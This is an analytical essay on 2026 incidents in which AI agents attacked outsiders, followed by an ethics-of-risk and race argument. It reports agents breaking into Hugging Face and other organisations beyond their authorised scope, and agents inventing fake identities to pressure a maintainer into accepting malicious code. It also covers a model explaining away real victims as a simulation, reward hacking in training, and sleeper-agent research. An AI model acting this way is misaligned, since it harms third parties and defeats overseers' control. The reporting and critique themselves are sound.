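AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters disabled to find out what they can do. Its agents therefore did not have to escape from anything. Between July 25 and 28, AISI ran 122 attempts at hacking challenges, using seven models. In 10 attempts, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, of which Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* attributes 17 to Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

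In the worst episode, an agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* reports that agents created fake online identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, into approving the code. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI considered this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

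According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI lists five possible contributing factors, one of which is that nobody had told the agents what they were not allowed to do online. A human tester would probably know without being told not to invent people to deceive a stranger. AISI had relied on a limit that it never stated and that nothing in the test environment enforced.

### How long each case took to come out

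| Event | When it happened | When the developer or tester learned of it | When those affected were told | When the public was told | Who spoke first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents reach the internet during training | By May 26 | Around May 26 | Date unclear | By August 26 | OpenAI |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, after Hugging Face had found the intrusion itself | July 16 by Hugging Face, July 21 by OpenAI | Hugging Face |
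| Anthropic models break into three organisations | From April | July 24 | July 27, with one still not reached on July 30 | July 30 | Anthropic |
| Agents in AISI's test target outsiders | July 25–28 | July 28 | Date unclear | August 4 | AISI |

In the three cases involving attacks on outsiders, the organizations published fairly soon after discovering what had happened. OpenAI took one day, Anthropic six and AISI seven. Discovering the incidents often took much longer. OpenAI took nine days from the first break-in at Hugging Face to connect it with its own agents. Anthropic took between 85 and 114 days to discover its earliest incident, depending on when in April it happened. AISI, which was watching its network traffic, took three days.

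These figures suggest that the developers' main problem was noticing what their agents had done. May was an exception. An OpenAI team saw agents on the internet around May 26, but the company did not publish a full account until up to three months later, after describing some of the events in a talk at the Black Hat security conference. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response had still not grasped the significance of the agents' messages. That may well be true, but it means that news of a containment failure had not reached the people inside the company who needed it, or the public. A table of disclosed incidents also leaves out any that a company discovered and kept quiet, as it might for commercial reasons.

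Anthropic and AISI came forward before any victim had complained publicly. OpenAI's admission followed a public report by Hugging Face, which had already gone to law enforcement, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out. OpenAI still deserves some credit, because its own monitoring raised the alert that started its investigation, and it contacted Hugging Face the day after. We can't know whether it would have told the public so quickly if Hugging Face had stayed silent.

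Anthropic's disclosure was voluntary, but it was also a response to OpenAI's. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI's announcement and found suspicious transcripts on the first day. If Hugging Face had missed the intrusion, as the two organisations that Anthropic reached had missed theirs, Anthropic might not have started its review for months.

### Mistakes in the test, mistakes by the model

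Very different failures can cause similar damage. In a misconfigured test, people leave open something they meant to close, as Anthropic and Irregular did with the internet connection. That reflects badly on their checks, but we learn little about the model from it. The remedy is fairly ordinary, since an engineer can confirm that a connection is closed before the test starts, whatever model is being tested.

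A model can also act on a false belief about where it is. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026. When real security scanners began installing the package, it took them for part of the exercise. The people who had told it that there was no internet bear much of the blame. But Anthropic accepts that, whatever the model believed, it went further than it ideally should have. The mistake could recur outside a test, because a model that explains away signs that its victims are real may do so even when nobody has misled it.

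Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face understood reasonably well what they were doing. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its intended scope but continued, giving as its reasons "task impossible, peers doing it". At least one agent recognised malicious activity and refused to take part. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried. Opus 4.7 partly belongs with the agents that understood what they were doing, because it kept attacking a company after recognising that the company was real.

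If a firm hires someone to break into a mock office but gives them a real address by mistake, most people would blame the firm. If the intruder realises that the office is real and carries on, much of the blame shifts to the intruder. We cannot fine or imprison a model, so in practice the blame goes back to the company that trained it. The charge is then more serious than failing to check a cable, because the company has made a system that recognises a limit and ignores it.

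Failures of this kind are also the most likely to recur. Telling an agent its limits will not help much if it already knows them. OpenAI's review of past training found that agents had increasingly learned to probe systems outside their tasks, and that training had sometimes rewarded them for it. In one exercise, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time. The site offered no way to set the time, so the agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. The training process scored this as a success. An agent trained like this may well do something similar whenever a task is difficult and an opening exists.

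METR based its conclusion that agents often knew they were out of bounds on samples of only 10 to 30 transcripts, although the quotations are hard to interpret any other way. There was too much material for people to read, so METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. Other copies of Sol had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that some of the analysis was deliberately misleading. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where it notes otherwise.

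### What the rates can show

AISI recorded unsanctioned action in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate is nearly 2,000 times as high, but it counts attempts, while Anthropic's counts only successful break-ins. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI's technical report as describing those attempts as unsuccessful, so AISI might have had no incidents by Anthropic's measure. AISI's agents also started with an internet connection, whereas Claude had been told there was none and had to come across one by chance.

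The 8% rate also doesn't describe a typical model, because Mythos 5 was responsible for most of the behavior AISI counted and five of the seven models showed none of it. All 122 runs were attempts at two challenges, so the rate may not hold for other tasks.

Whether an agent joined the Hugging Face attack depended heavily on its situation. If "tens of thousands" of agents means at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of them. But of the 533 agents that METR counted as already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. The agents were also sharing tools and following each other's lead, so their decisions were not independent. One agent found a way in, another posted a working copy of it, and hundreds left their tasks to join. A developer could run agents like these for months without trouble and then have hundreds of failures in a day, which no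 one would expect from the average failure rate per run.

All these tests ran with weaker safeguards than customers get. OpenAI has since found in preliminary experiments that its usual product instructions and software can make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure outside the task. The rates above are therefore more relevant to the labs, where models are often trained and tested without these protections. It would be wrong to apply them to people using ChatGPT at work.

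### Corrected errors or missed warnings

The developers describe the failures mainly as testing errors that did limited harm and that they have since addressed. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and is somewhat encouraged that its newest model was the one that stopped. It rightly adds that three isolated incidents are not a controlled comparison. OpenAI calls the attack "an outlier scenario" that required impossible tasks, unusually persistent models and messages that led other agents astray. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, and an employee who helped write the company's technical account told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn’t trying to break things".

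Critics focus more on what the companies could have prevented. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and failed to act on others. Country News sees the AISI case as evidence of lax safeguards in testing agents that companies are already selling as the future of business. According to Pinsent Masons, some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but Hugging Face had called in law enforcement before it knew who was responsible, which makes a stunt unlikely in that case.

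Anthropic's interpretation is persuasive about the open connection but less so about Opus 4.7, which continued after the misunderstanding had cleared up. OpenAI's description of the attack as an "outlier" is harder to accept. The scale of the attack was unusual, but the factors behind it were not. OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, no model it tried had solved any of a group of tasks that made up more than a fifth of the test, and agents had been using improvised message boards since May. On July 19, agents from a different internal model, in the same family as Astra, used what earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to OpenAI's systems. OpenAI itself says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response.

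OpenAI also argues that the automatic reviewer in its coding product would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the attack runs it tested. This is useful evidence about the product, but the monitoring OpenAI had in place flagged the agents' behaviour on June 27, and staff let the test continue.

Nobody has reported lasting damage to the public. OpenAI's repairs on July 5 and 6 held for about two days, but its corrections after July 20 were extensive. It removed the shared service from its research environment, initially blocked all outgoing network access for agents there, and shut down the model responsible for most of the attack.

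## Exposing people to a risk they have not accepted

The people whom AI agents attacked in 2026 had not agreed to take part in an experiment. Hugging Face's engineers had to rebuild machines because of a test that OpenAI was running for its own purposes, and the maintainer who rejected the malicious code in AISI's test had not volunteered either. They came out of it fairly well. But critics of the labs argue that everyone else faces a similar risk on a much larger scale, and that the companies have no right to impose it. The argument has five premises:

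1. Nobody has shown that they can contain frontier systems.
2. If containment fails, people outside the company could suffer grave harm.
3. Those people have not agreed to the risk and cannot avoid it.
4. It is wrong to expose people to such a risk without a justification that they could reasonably accept.
5. Nobody has given them one.

If all five are true, the labs are wrong to build these systems now. The conclusion would not apply to a lab that proved it could contain its systems or found a good enough justification, so the argument does not permanently rule out building them.

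The first premise is the best supported, given the July attack and the limits of testing. A defender of the labs could correctly reply that nobody has proved cars safe either, but we have more than a century of records of how many people cars kill, and no such record for a new frontier model.

The second premise is better supported for some harms than for others. Agents that can take control of Hugging Face's servers could probably do the same to a badly defended hospital, so a damaging cyberattack is easy to imagine. Human extinction has no precedent, so anyone who includes it among the harms has to rely on forecasts.

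A serious objection to the third premise is that people accept many risks through their governments. The neighbours of a nuclear power station did not each consent to it, but a public body licensed the plant and could have refused. Governments also have some power over AI. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), the White House forced Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June on national security grounds. By then Anthropic had trained both models, and no US authority had licensed the training. Customers have agreed to some terms of use, but that doesn't mean they have agreed to the training of the next model. People also can't opt out of the risk by closing their accounts, because they would still depend on banks and hospitals that an agent could attack.

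The fourth premise requires a justification people could accept rather than their actual agreement, because nobody could build a road if every person near it had a veto. Whether people could accept a justification depends partly on how large the risk is.

### What people inside the labs think the odds are

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned from Anthropic on September 8, 2026, after three years of pre-training research, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He considered both companies' safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, though The Next Web points out that he did not call it fake. He said researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped.

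He thought that many OpenAI employees had not grasped what was at stake, according to Free Press Journal's *It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade*. He thought Anthropic's employees had, but felt obliged to race in case someone less careful got there first. He called this a "hubristic gamble" that a company should not decide on in its internal chats. Part of his objection would stand even if the gamble were a good one, because he does not think it is Anthropic's to make. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested.

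In October, Coxon told the New York City Council that on the current path it was "more likely than not" that humanity would lose control of AI, which could end in extinction. His reasons, according to the Korea Times' *'Reckless' AI firms can't control models, says whistleblower*, were that developers don't know how to stop models from forming their own goals and lack the safeguards to stop them from acting on those goals. He wanted frontier development to slow down so that researchers would have time to work on both problems. In his earlier resignation thread, he suggested that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving the models' capabilities.

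In a public reply agreeing with Coxon, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, estimated a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade. He believed that Anthropic was doing its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Samuel Marks, who leads the company's research on overseeing advanced models, gave no number but said that more senior employees at AI developers tend to be more concerned, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

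These estimates aren't directly comparable. Coxon's is for losing control, which people might survive, and neither he nor Amodei gave a date. The estimates are also personal judgements, and The Next Web notes that many serious researchers give far lower figures, some effectively zero.

Still, a person's own estimate of a risk matters when we judge their conduct. A driver who thinks the brakes have a one-in-ten chance of failing is more to blame for setting off than one who believes they work, even if the cars are identical. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport treats Hubinger's statement as a threat. That is unfair to Hubinger, whose job is to reduce the danger and who may well be reducing it. The complaint is more reasonable against a company whose chief executive gives similar odds and keeps building.

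Other industries have had to decide how much risk they may impose on the public. Britain's Health and Safety Executive set out limits in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), drawing on its earlier work on nuclear power stations. It treats an imposed risk of death above one in 10,000 a year for a member of the public as intolerable in normal circumstances. It regards a risk below one in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

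A 10% risk spread evenly over ten years is about 1.05% a year (0.9895^10 ≈ 0.9). Hubinger's figure is therefore at least 100 times the British limit. Amodei's lower figure would be about ten times the limit even if he meant it to cover a whole century. The comparison is a little unfair to any single lab, because the British limits apply to one site and Hubinger's estimate covers everyone's AI. But if five labs shared the risk equally, each lab's share would still be about twenty times the limit.

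The standard requires the chance of catastrophe over a decade to be below about one in 1,000. Even if Hubinger's estimate were 100 times too high, the risk would be only just tolerable. Someone who puts the chance near zero has no reason to fault the labs for exposing people to this risk.

### Numbers with no record behind them

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car crash from millions of past crashes. Astronomers have few asteroid disasters to count, but they can calculate the chance of an impact because they understand how asteroids move. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI extinction has neither a past record nor an accepted theory, so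 forecasters rely on personal judgement, and nobody can check their skill at predicting an event that has never happened.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom because of contested beliefs that reasonable citizens can reject, and that estimates of doom are such beliefs. This is close to the fourth premise, which critics of the labs use to demand a justification for the risk that outsiders could accept. Narayanan and Kapoor apply a similar standard to a ban, demanding a justification that developers could accept.

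The usual reply is that not knowing how large a risk is does not justify exposing people to it. If nobody can estimate the risk, the labs can't either, so they have no basis for assuring anyone that it is small. If a company wanted to bury unlabelled drums next to a reservoir, and argued in its defence that no chemist could calculate the chance of a leak poisoning the town, most towns would tell it to find out what was in the drums first.

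The reply is a good one, but taken too far it would rule out every new technology. The risks of any new technology are partly unknown, and if ignorance were enough to stop people, nobody could have tried the first vaccine. The townspeople have a reason to worry about the drums because they know that buried chemicals have poisoned water before. Since 2026 we have had that kind of reason to worry about agents attacking outside computers. The route to extinction is still conjecture, though some very well-informed people find it plausible. I think the reply is strong enough to support strict conditions on training models that can hack, but it is a much weaker argument for banning all frontier development.

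### Three ways of judging an imposed risk

Philosophers have proposed several tests for when one person may put another at risk. An invented case shows how much these tests differ. A lab wants to train a model with strong hacking skills in an enclosure it has not fully tested. The lab estimates a one-in-1,000 chance that the model will escape and disable hospital systems, killing 10,000 people. If all goes well, hospitals will use the finished model to fix weaknesses in their software, which the lab expects to save 100 lives a year. The lab could spend six months testing the enclosure first.

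The first test is expected value, which multiplies each outcome by its probability and adds up the results. A one-in-1,000 chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten deaths. Waiting six months would result in 50 deaths and could prevent at most those ten, so by this test the lab should start now. The test has the merit of including the people who die when nobody acts, but its result doesn't depend on who bears the risk. It would be the same if all 10,000 potential victims lived in a country whose hospitals would never get the model.

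Theories of rights start with the person exposed to the risk. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick asked how small a risk of violating someone's rights must be before imposing it is permissible. If every such risk were forbidden, nobody could drive, but any cut-off looks arbitrary. He considered letting people impose risks if they compensate anyone they harm. That would be impossible after extinction, and to cover 10,000 deaths the lab would need money or insurance that may be hard to get. Nolan quotes a warning in Anthropic's share prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

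Sven Ove Hansson's *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003) avoids the need for a cut-off. Hansson argues that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. This right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic can meet this condition, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel. The lab's run does not, because it endangers people who will gain nothing from the model and who impose no comparable risk in return. Six months of testing would not change this, but the run might meet the condition if the lab gave the model to hospitals wherever people are at risk and let those people's representatives help set the rules.

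The third test is precaution. Many versions of the precautionary principle are so loose that they would forbid almost anything, including precautions. Stephen Gardiner tried to fix this in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) by borrowing conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. We should choose the option with the least bad worst case, Gardiner argues, when:

- we have no reliable probabilities;
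- we care relatively little about what we could gain beyond what the safe option guarantees;
- the other options could lead to outcomes we cannot accept.

He also requires the threats to be realistic, to rule out fanciful ones. In the invented case, an escape is realistic, 10,000 deaths are unacceptable, and the one-in-1,000 figure applies to an enclosure that nobody has fully tested. The second condition is the difficult one, because it requires us to treat the 50 lives lost by waiting as a relatively small matter, and the patients concerned would surely object. If we do treat that loss as relatively small, the lab should wait.

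Someone guided by expected value would start the run today. Someone who follows Gardiner would wait for the tests, but would have no further precautionary objection once they gave a reliable figure. Hansson's condition could allow the run today if the terms were fair, and would still forbid it after the tests if the terms remained unfair. People who argue over whether a lab should "take the risk" often apply different standards, so more evidence about the enclosure would settle the question for only some of them.

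### The case for building

More capable AI could enormously benefit medical research, energy and ordinary prosperity, and people will die waiting for treatments it might have found. This is the most serious attempt to justify exposing people to a risk they have not accepted. Two papers quantify the argument.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction would be worth taking for faster economic growth. Using the AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by a fraction g but carries a probability δ of killing everyone. Let v be the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of consumption. For the United States Jones puts v at about 6, since people value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as

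δ × v < g

If growth is 10% a year and the annual chance of extinction is 1%, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption and the gain is 10%, so society should start taking the risk. People value life more as they become richer, and society should stop when v, the value of life in years of consumption, reaches 10. In one standard version of the model (logarithmic utility), this takes 40 years. Consumption by then is 55 times as high, and the chance that humanity has died out along the way is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three. If extra consumption loses its value faster, society should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of about 4%. If the annual risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should not start.

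Jones says that the 1% and 2% figures are "completely made up". They illustrate how a difference well within the range of expert disagreement changes the result from 40 years of AI to none.

In a second version, society takes the risk only once, when it adopts the technology. Growth then rises from 2% to 10% a year, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth accepting. He repeats the calculation for an AI that also halves the death rate, which in his model raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years.

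| How fast extra consumption loses its value | Highest acceptable risk of extinction, growth only | Highest acceptable risk if the death rate also halves |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to logarithmic) | 35% | 57% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Amodei's range of 10% to 25% is far too high in the lower two rows if AI brings only wealth, but acceptable in every row if it also doubles lifespans. Longer life matters more because it is the same kind of good that extinction would take away, while people who are already rich gain little from more money. Anyone using this model to defend a risk in Amodei's range therefore has to argue that AI will greatly extend lives as well as increase wealth, unless they think extra wealth keeps most of its value as people get richer.

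The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones accepts that many people would disagree and that their view could lead to lower limits.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, focuses on lifespan and reaches a much bolder conclusion. He argues that forgoing superintelligence is not safe either, because about 170,000 people die every day. He compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease. If he is right, Gardiner's rule is hard to apply, because the supposedly safe choice guarantees so little.

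Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. He also assumes that superintelligence, if it goes well, would hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it lengthens the average life when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If success would add only 20 years, the limit falls to a third.

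Of course, nobody has to choose between now and never. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, while people go on dying of other causes. From Bostrom's formulas for this trade-off, it follows that waiting stops being worthwhile once the risk of extinction has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)

Here m₀ is the annual risk of death today, m₁ is the risk after a success, and r is the rate at which safety work reduces the danger. Bostrom sets m₀ at 2.5% and m₁ at about 0.07%. If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining danger each year, r is about 10.5% and the formula gives 18.6%. Someone who accepts Amodei's upper figure of 25% should therefore wait just under three years, while someone who accepts his lower figure of 10% should launch immediately.

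The 2.5% figure is one divided by 40 years, and it seems too high. About 170,000 people die each day, which is about 62 million a year, or roughly 0.75% of the world's population. Most people alive today are decades from death, so a short delay would lead to far fewer deaths than the formula implies. With a rate of 0.75%, launching immediately makes sense only if the risk is below about 6%, so at 10% it is better to wait.

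The best wait also depends on other assumptions. For a starting risk of 20% and the same rate of safety progress, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best wait of about eight months. Discounting future years by 3% annually raises it to 2.6 years. If life after success would also be twice as good, the best wait is zero.

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now, and he says that the analysis does not by itself support any policy. He tentatively advises moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing briefly before deploying it fully, since researchers will learn most from studying the real system. But in his model, all the danger from AI comes at the moment of launch. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in testing, at about the stage when Bostrom would have researchers hold the system back and study it.

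The surgery comparison also leaves out the patient's consent, which hospitals require. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objected that Bostrom ignores the patient's preferences and lets a social planner decide on the operation. People may want their children to live, or the world not to end, regardless of how many years they get themselves. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that the paper's moral stance is correct, only that it may be part of a more plausible view.

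The patients would also not all choose the same date. Bostrom notes that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, but that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept a higher one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom, who at 58 is old enough to have something to gain from haste, calls the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Even if the calculations are right about the average person, they don't establish who may choose on everyone's behalf.

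### If the danger is ordinary, or the system can be trusted

One can also answer the argument by denying that the risk is special. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI resembles electricity or the internet more than a new species. Companies and public bodies take years or decades to adopt a powerful tool, which gives people time to find its faults. On this view, familiar methods such as audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes can keep the risks manageable.

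Much of what went wrong in 2026 came from faults that engineers know how to fix, such as an open internet connection and a poorly secured shared service. Hindustan Times reports that Amodei all but admitted that the summer's break-ins were avoidable errors, and that he pointed to commercial aviation as an industry that combines competition with a strong safety culture. He argued that a slower pace would leave more resources for running things properly.

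But slow adoption offers little protection against an accident inside a lab. The agents attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had sold the main model to anyone. Some of them also understood that they were exceeding their limits, which makes them different from normal technologies such as electricity. Even if AI is a normal technology, the labs should have the duties that come with one. Airlines and chemical plants need permission to operate, and outside authorities can shut them down. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the size of the danger, the labs may keep building, but they should have to meet similar conditions.

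Some people would reject the demand for containment, arguing that a well-aligned system does not try to exceed its limits and so does not need to be contained. Some work in this direction is encouraging. Hindustan Times describes an OpenAI method called "confessions", which rewards a model separately for truthfully reporting how it completed a task. In tests, the models were overwhelmingly truthful, even when they had broken the rules.

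Alignment would be a good answer to fears of a runaway AI if developers could be sure of it, but at the moment none can. Astra still looked for a way around a barrier in 19% of runs in OpenAI's office test, and Hubinger admits that Anthropic has no plan for aligning superintelligence. A developer that can't verify alignment has reason to contain its systems, just as a bank with mostly honest employees locks its vault because it can't always tell which ones are honest.

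A perfectly obedient system could also harm outsiders if its owner told it to. One participant in the discussion of Bostrom's paper warned of a near miss that was "becoming more probable day by day", in which the powerful align AI to themselves and keep everyone else permanently at their mercy. That risk would give outsiders even more reason to ask for a say in what the labs build.

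## The argument that someone else would build it anyway

A lab can accept that it is exposing people to a risk they never agreed to and still keep building. It can say that those people would gain nothing if it stopped, because another company would expose them to the same danger or a worse one. Spelled out, the argument has five premises:

1. Other developers will build these systems whatever this lab does.
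2. They will do so at about the same time.
3. This lab is more careful than whoever would take its place.
4. Being at the frontier lets it do safety research and influence rules in ways it otherwise couldn't.
5. Its presence doesn't speed up the race enough to cancel those gains.

If all five are true, people are safer with the lab than without it. Outsiders could reasonably accept that justification if they had some way to check it.

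In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". They founded OpenAI that December. When Musk launched xAI in 2023, he said he would pause work on superintelligence if he could, but that a pause wasn't realistic. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika applied the argument to countries in February 2025, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development".

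*Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic's 2023 statement of strategy, treats rapid AI progress as something to prepare for. The constitution the company later wrote for Claude, which describes how the model should behave, states the argument more directly, calling Anthropic's work a calculated bet that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, safety-focused developers should be at the frontier.

Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese lab DeepSeek, makes the same argument in a blog post translated in Zhang (2026), *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. He expects AI to match him at his own speciality within a year. If he slacked off or sabotaged the training, he wrote, other companies' models "would develop all the same". He also wants DeepSeek to have the most advanced AI because he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share it with everyone.

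### Amodei's reasons against stopping

Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the November 30 essay that announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run. He gave three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. Only the first depends on what anyone else would do. The other two would be equally strong or weak if Anthropic were the only AI company in the world.

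Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely. Someone who relied entirely on the replacement argument could not promise this, because if rivals were going to build an unsafe system anyway, a slightly more careful lab would still have a reason to build it first. Amodei evidently thinks this reason no longer holds above some level of danger, though he doesn't say what level. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds no explanation of why Amodei believes AI can be built safely, or of how he would discover that it can't.

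Mowshowitz also wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if every relevant party joined it. If so, Anthropic keeps building because of competition. Mowshowitz suspects Amodei's answer is no, which would mean that Amodei would want to build even without competitors and has to defend that on the benefits and safety alone.

Amodei has become more willing to slow down. In January 2026, *The Adolescence of Technology* called even a substantial slowdown untenable, because authoritarian countries would keep going if companies in democracies slowed down. He saw a path only to "a slight moderation". Denying chips to autocracies, he argued, would give democracies a buffer, and they could use some of it to build more carefully. By September he was calling for a slowdown, though not a halt, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). His two new reasons were AI's growing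 role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He still thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead allows.

Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis backed the September essay soon after it appeared. So the people most likely to build the technology if a rival stopped all said they would rather go slower. This counts against the view that the race is inevitable, although an endorsement is easy to give when it binds nobody. Governments were less willing. Donald Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins", and the Global Times, a Chinese state-backed newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" aimed at China, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* reports.

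In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but calls the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks how a marginal advantage in frontier models would turn into military domination when factories, energy and alliances also matter. And if AI did become powerful enough to outweigh all of those, he sees no reason to assume that the United States would still control it. This last point is a strong argument against racing, because the United States would gain little by being first to build a system that nobody can contain.

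### How far apart the developers are

The American labs are usually within a few months of one another and rarely lead Chinese developers by more than six months to a year, according to figures from Amodei in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. Most of the strongest open models, which anyone can download and nobody can recall after release, now come from Chinese developers, so the gap between open models and the American leaders is similar.

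Qian argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that Americans keep finding reasons to think this gap is about to close. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, for instance, but that is of limited use without advanced chips, which China lacks. People also point to star researchers who have returned to China, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough for the US to slow down, and none had a clear answer.

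All these gaps measure how quickly others follow while the leader is still advancing, so they don't show how long the others would take if it stopped. Followers learn from the leader's publications and from knowing that something can be done. Amodei also wants the US to crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one. He and others accuse Chinese labs of doing this. If distillation helps those labs as much as he fears, some Chinese progress depends on American progress and would slow down if the American labs did.

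The argument about timing is still fairly good for a single American lab. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI would probably have equivalent models within months, and the reverse is also true. It is a much weaker argument against all the American labs slowing down together, because their nearest competitors are six to 12 months behind and short of chips.

A company also can't easily tell critics that its rivals would have built the same thing just as soon if it tells customers that it is well ahead. In the draft that leaked in March, Anthropic described Mythos as far ahead of any other model in cyber capabilities. If so, nobody else was about to build the same thing. OpenAI had a similarly concerning model by the summer, so the world might have gained only a few months if Anthropic had held off, but that is a long time for repairing software.

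### Who is more careful

OpenAI's founders thought they would be safer than Google, Anthropic's founders thought they would be safer than OpenAI, and Musk thought he could do better than any of them. Only one lab can be the most careful, but several could each be more careful than the company that would likely replace it.

The record of 2026 doesn't settle how the companies rank on safety. OpenAI's agents did the most serious damage, but Anthropic took much longer to notice its own models' break-ins, and its Mythos 5 accounted for most of the unsanctioned actions in the UK institute's test. Differences in what each company tests and how hard it looks for problems could explain much of this. In his September essay, Amodei urged every frontier company to act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it. That is sensible advice, but he was hardly claiming that Anthropic is different from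 the others.

The strength of this argument depends on how a lab compares with the companies that would take over its work. If Anthropic closed, its customers and researchers would mostly go to OpenAI and Google, and few would go to the most reckless lab. The safety gain from Anthropic staying open is therefore smaller than it would be if the most reckless lab replaced it, which is the comparison people making the argument often have in mind.

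### What being at the frontier is good for

Some safety research needs large models. In 2023 Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described Evan Hubinger training a version of Claude to secretly pursue the goal of using the word "paperclip" as often as possible. He was testing whether standard training would remove the deception. Hubinger and colleagues reported in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that safety training often failed to remove hidden behaviour they had planted in models. The behaviour was most persistent in the largest models, so experiments on small models alone would have made safety training look more effective.

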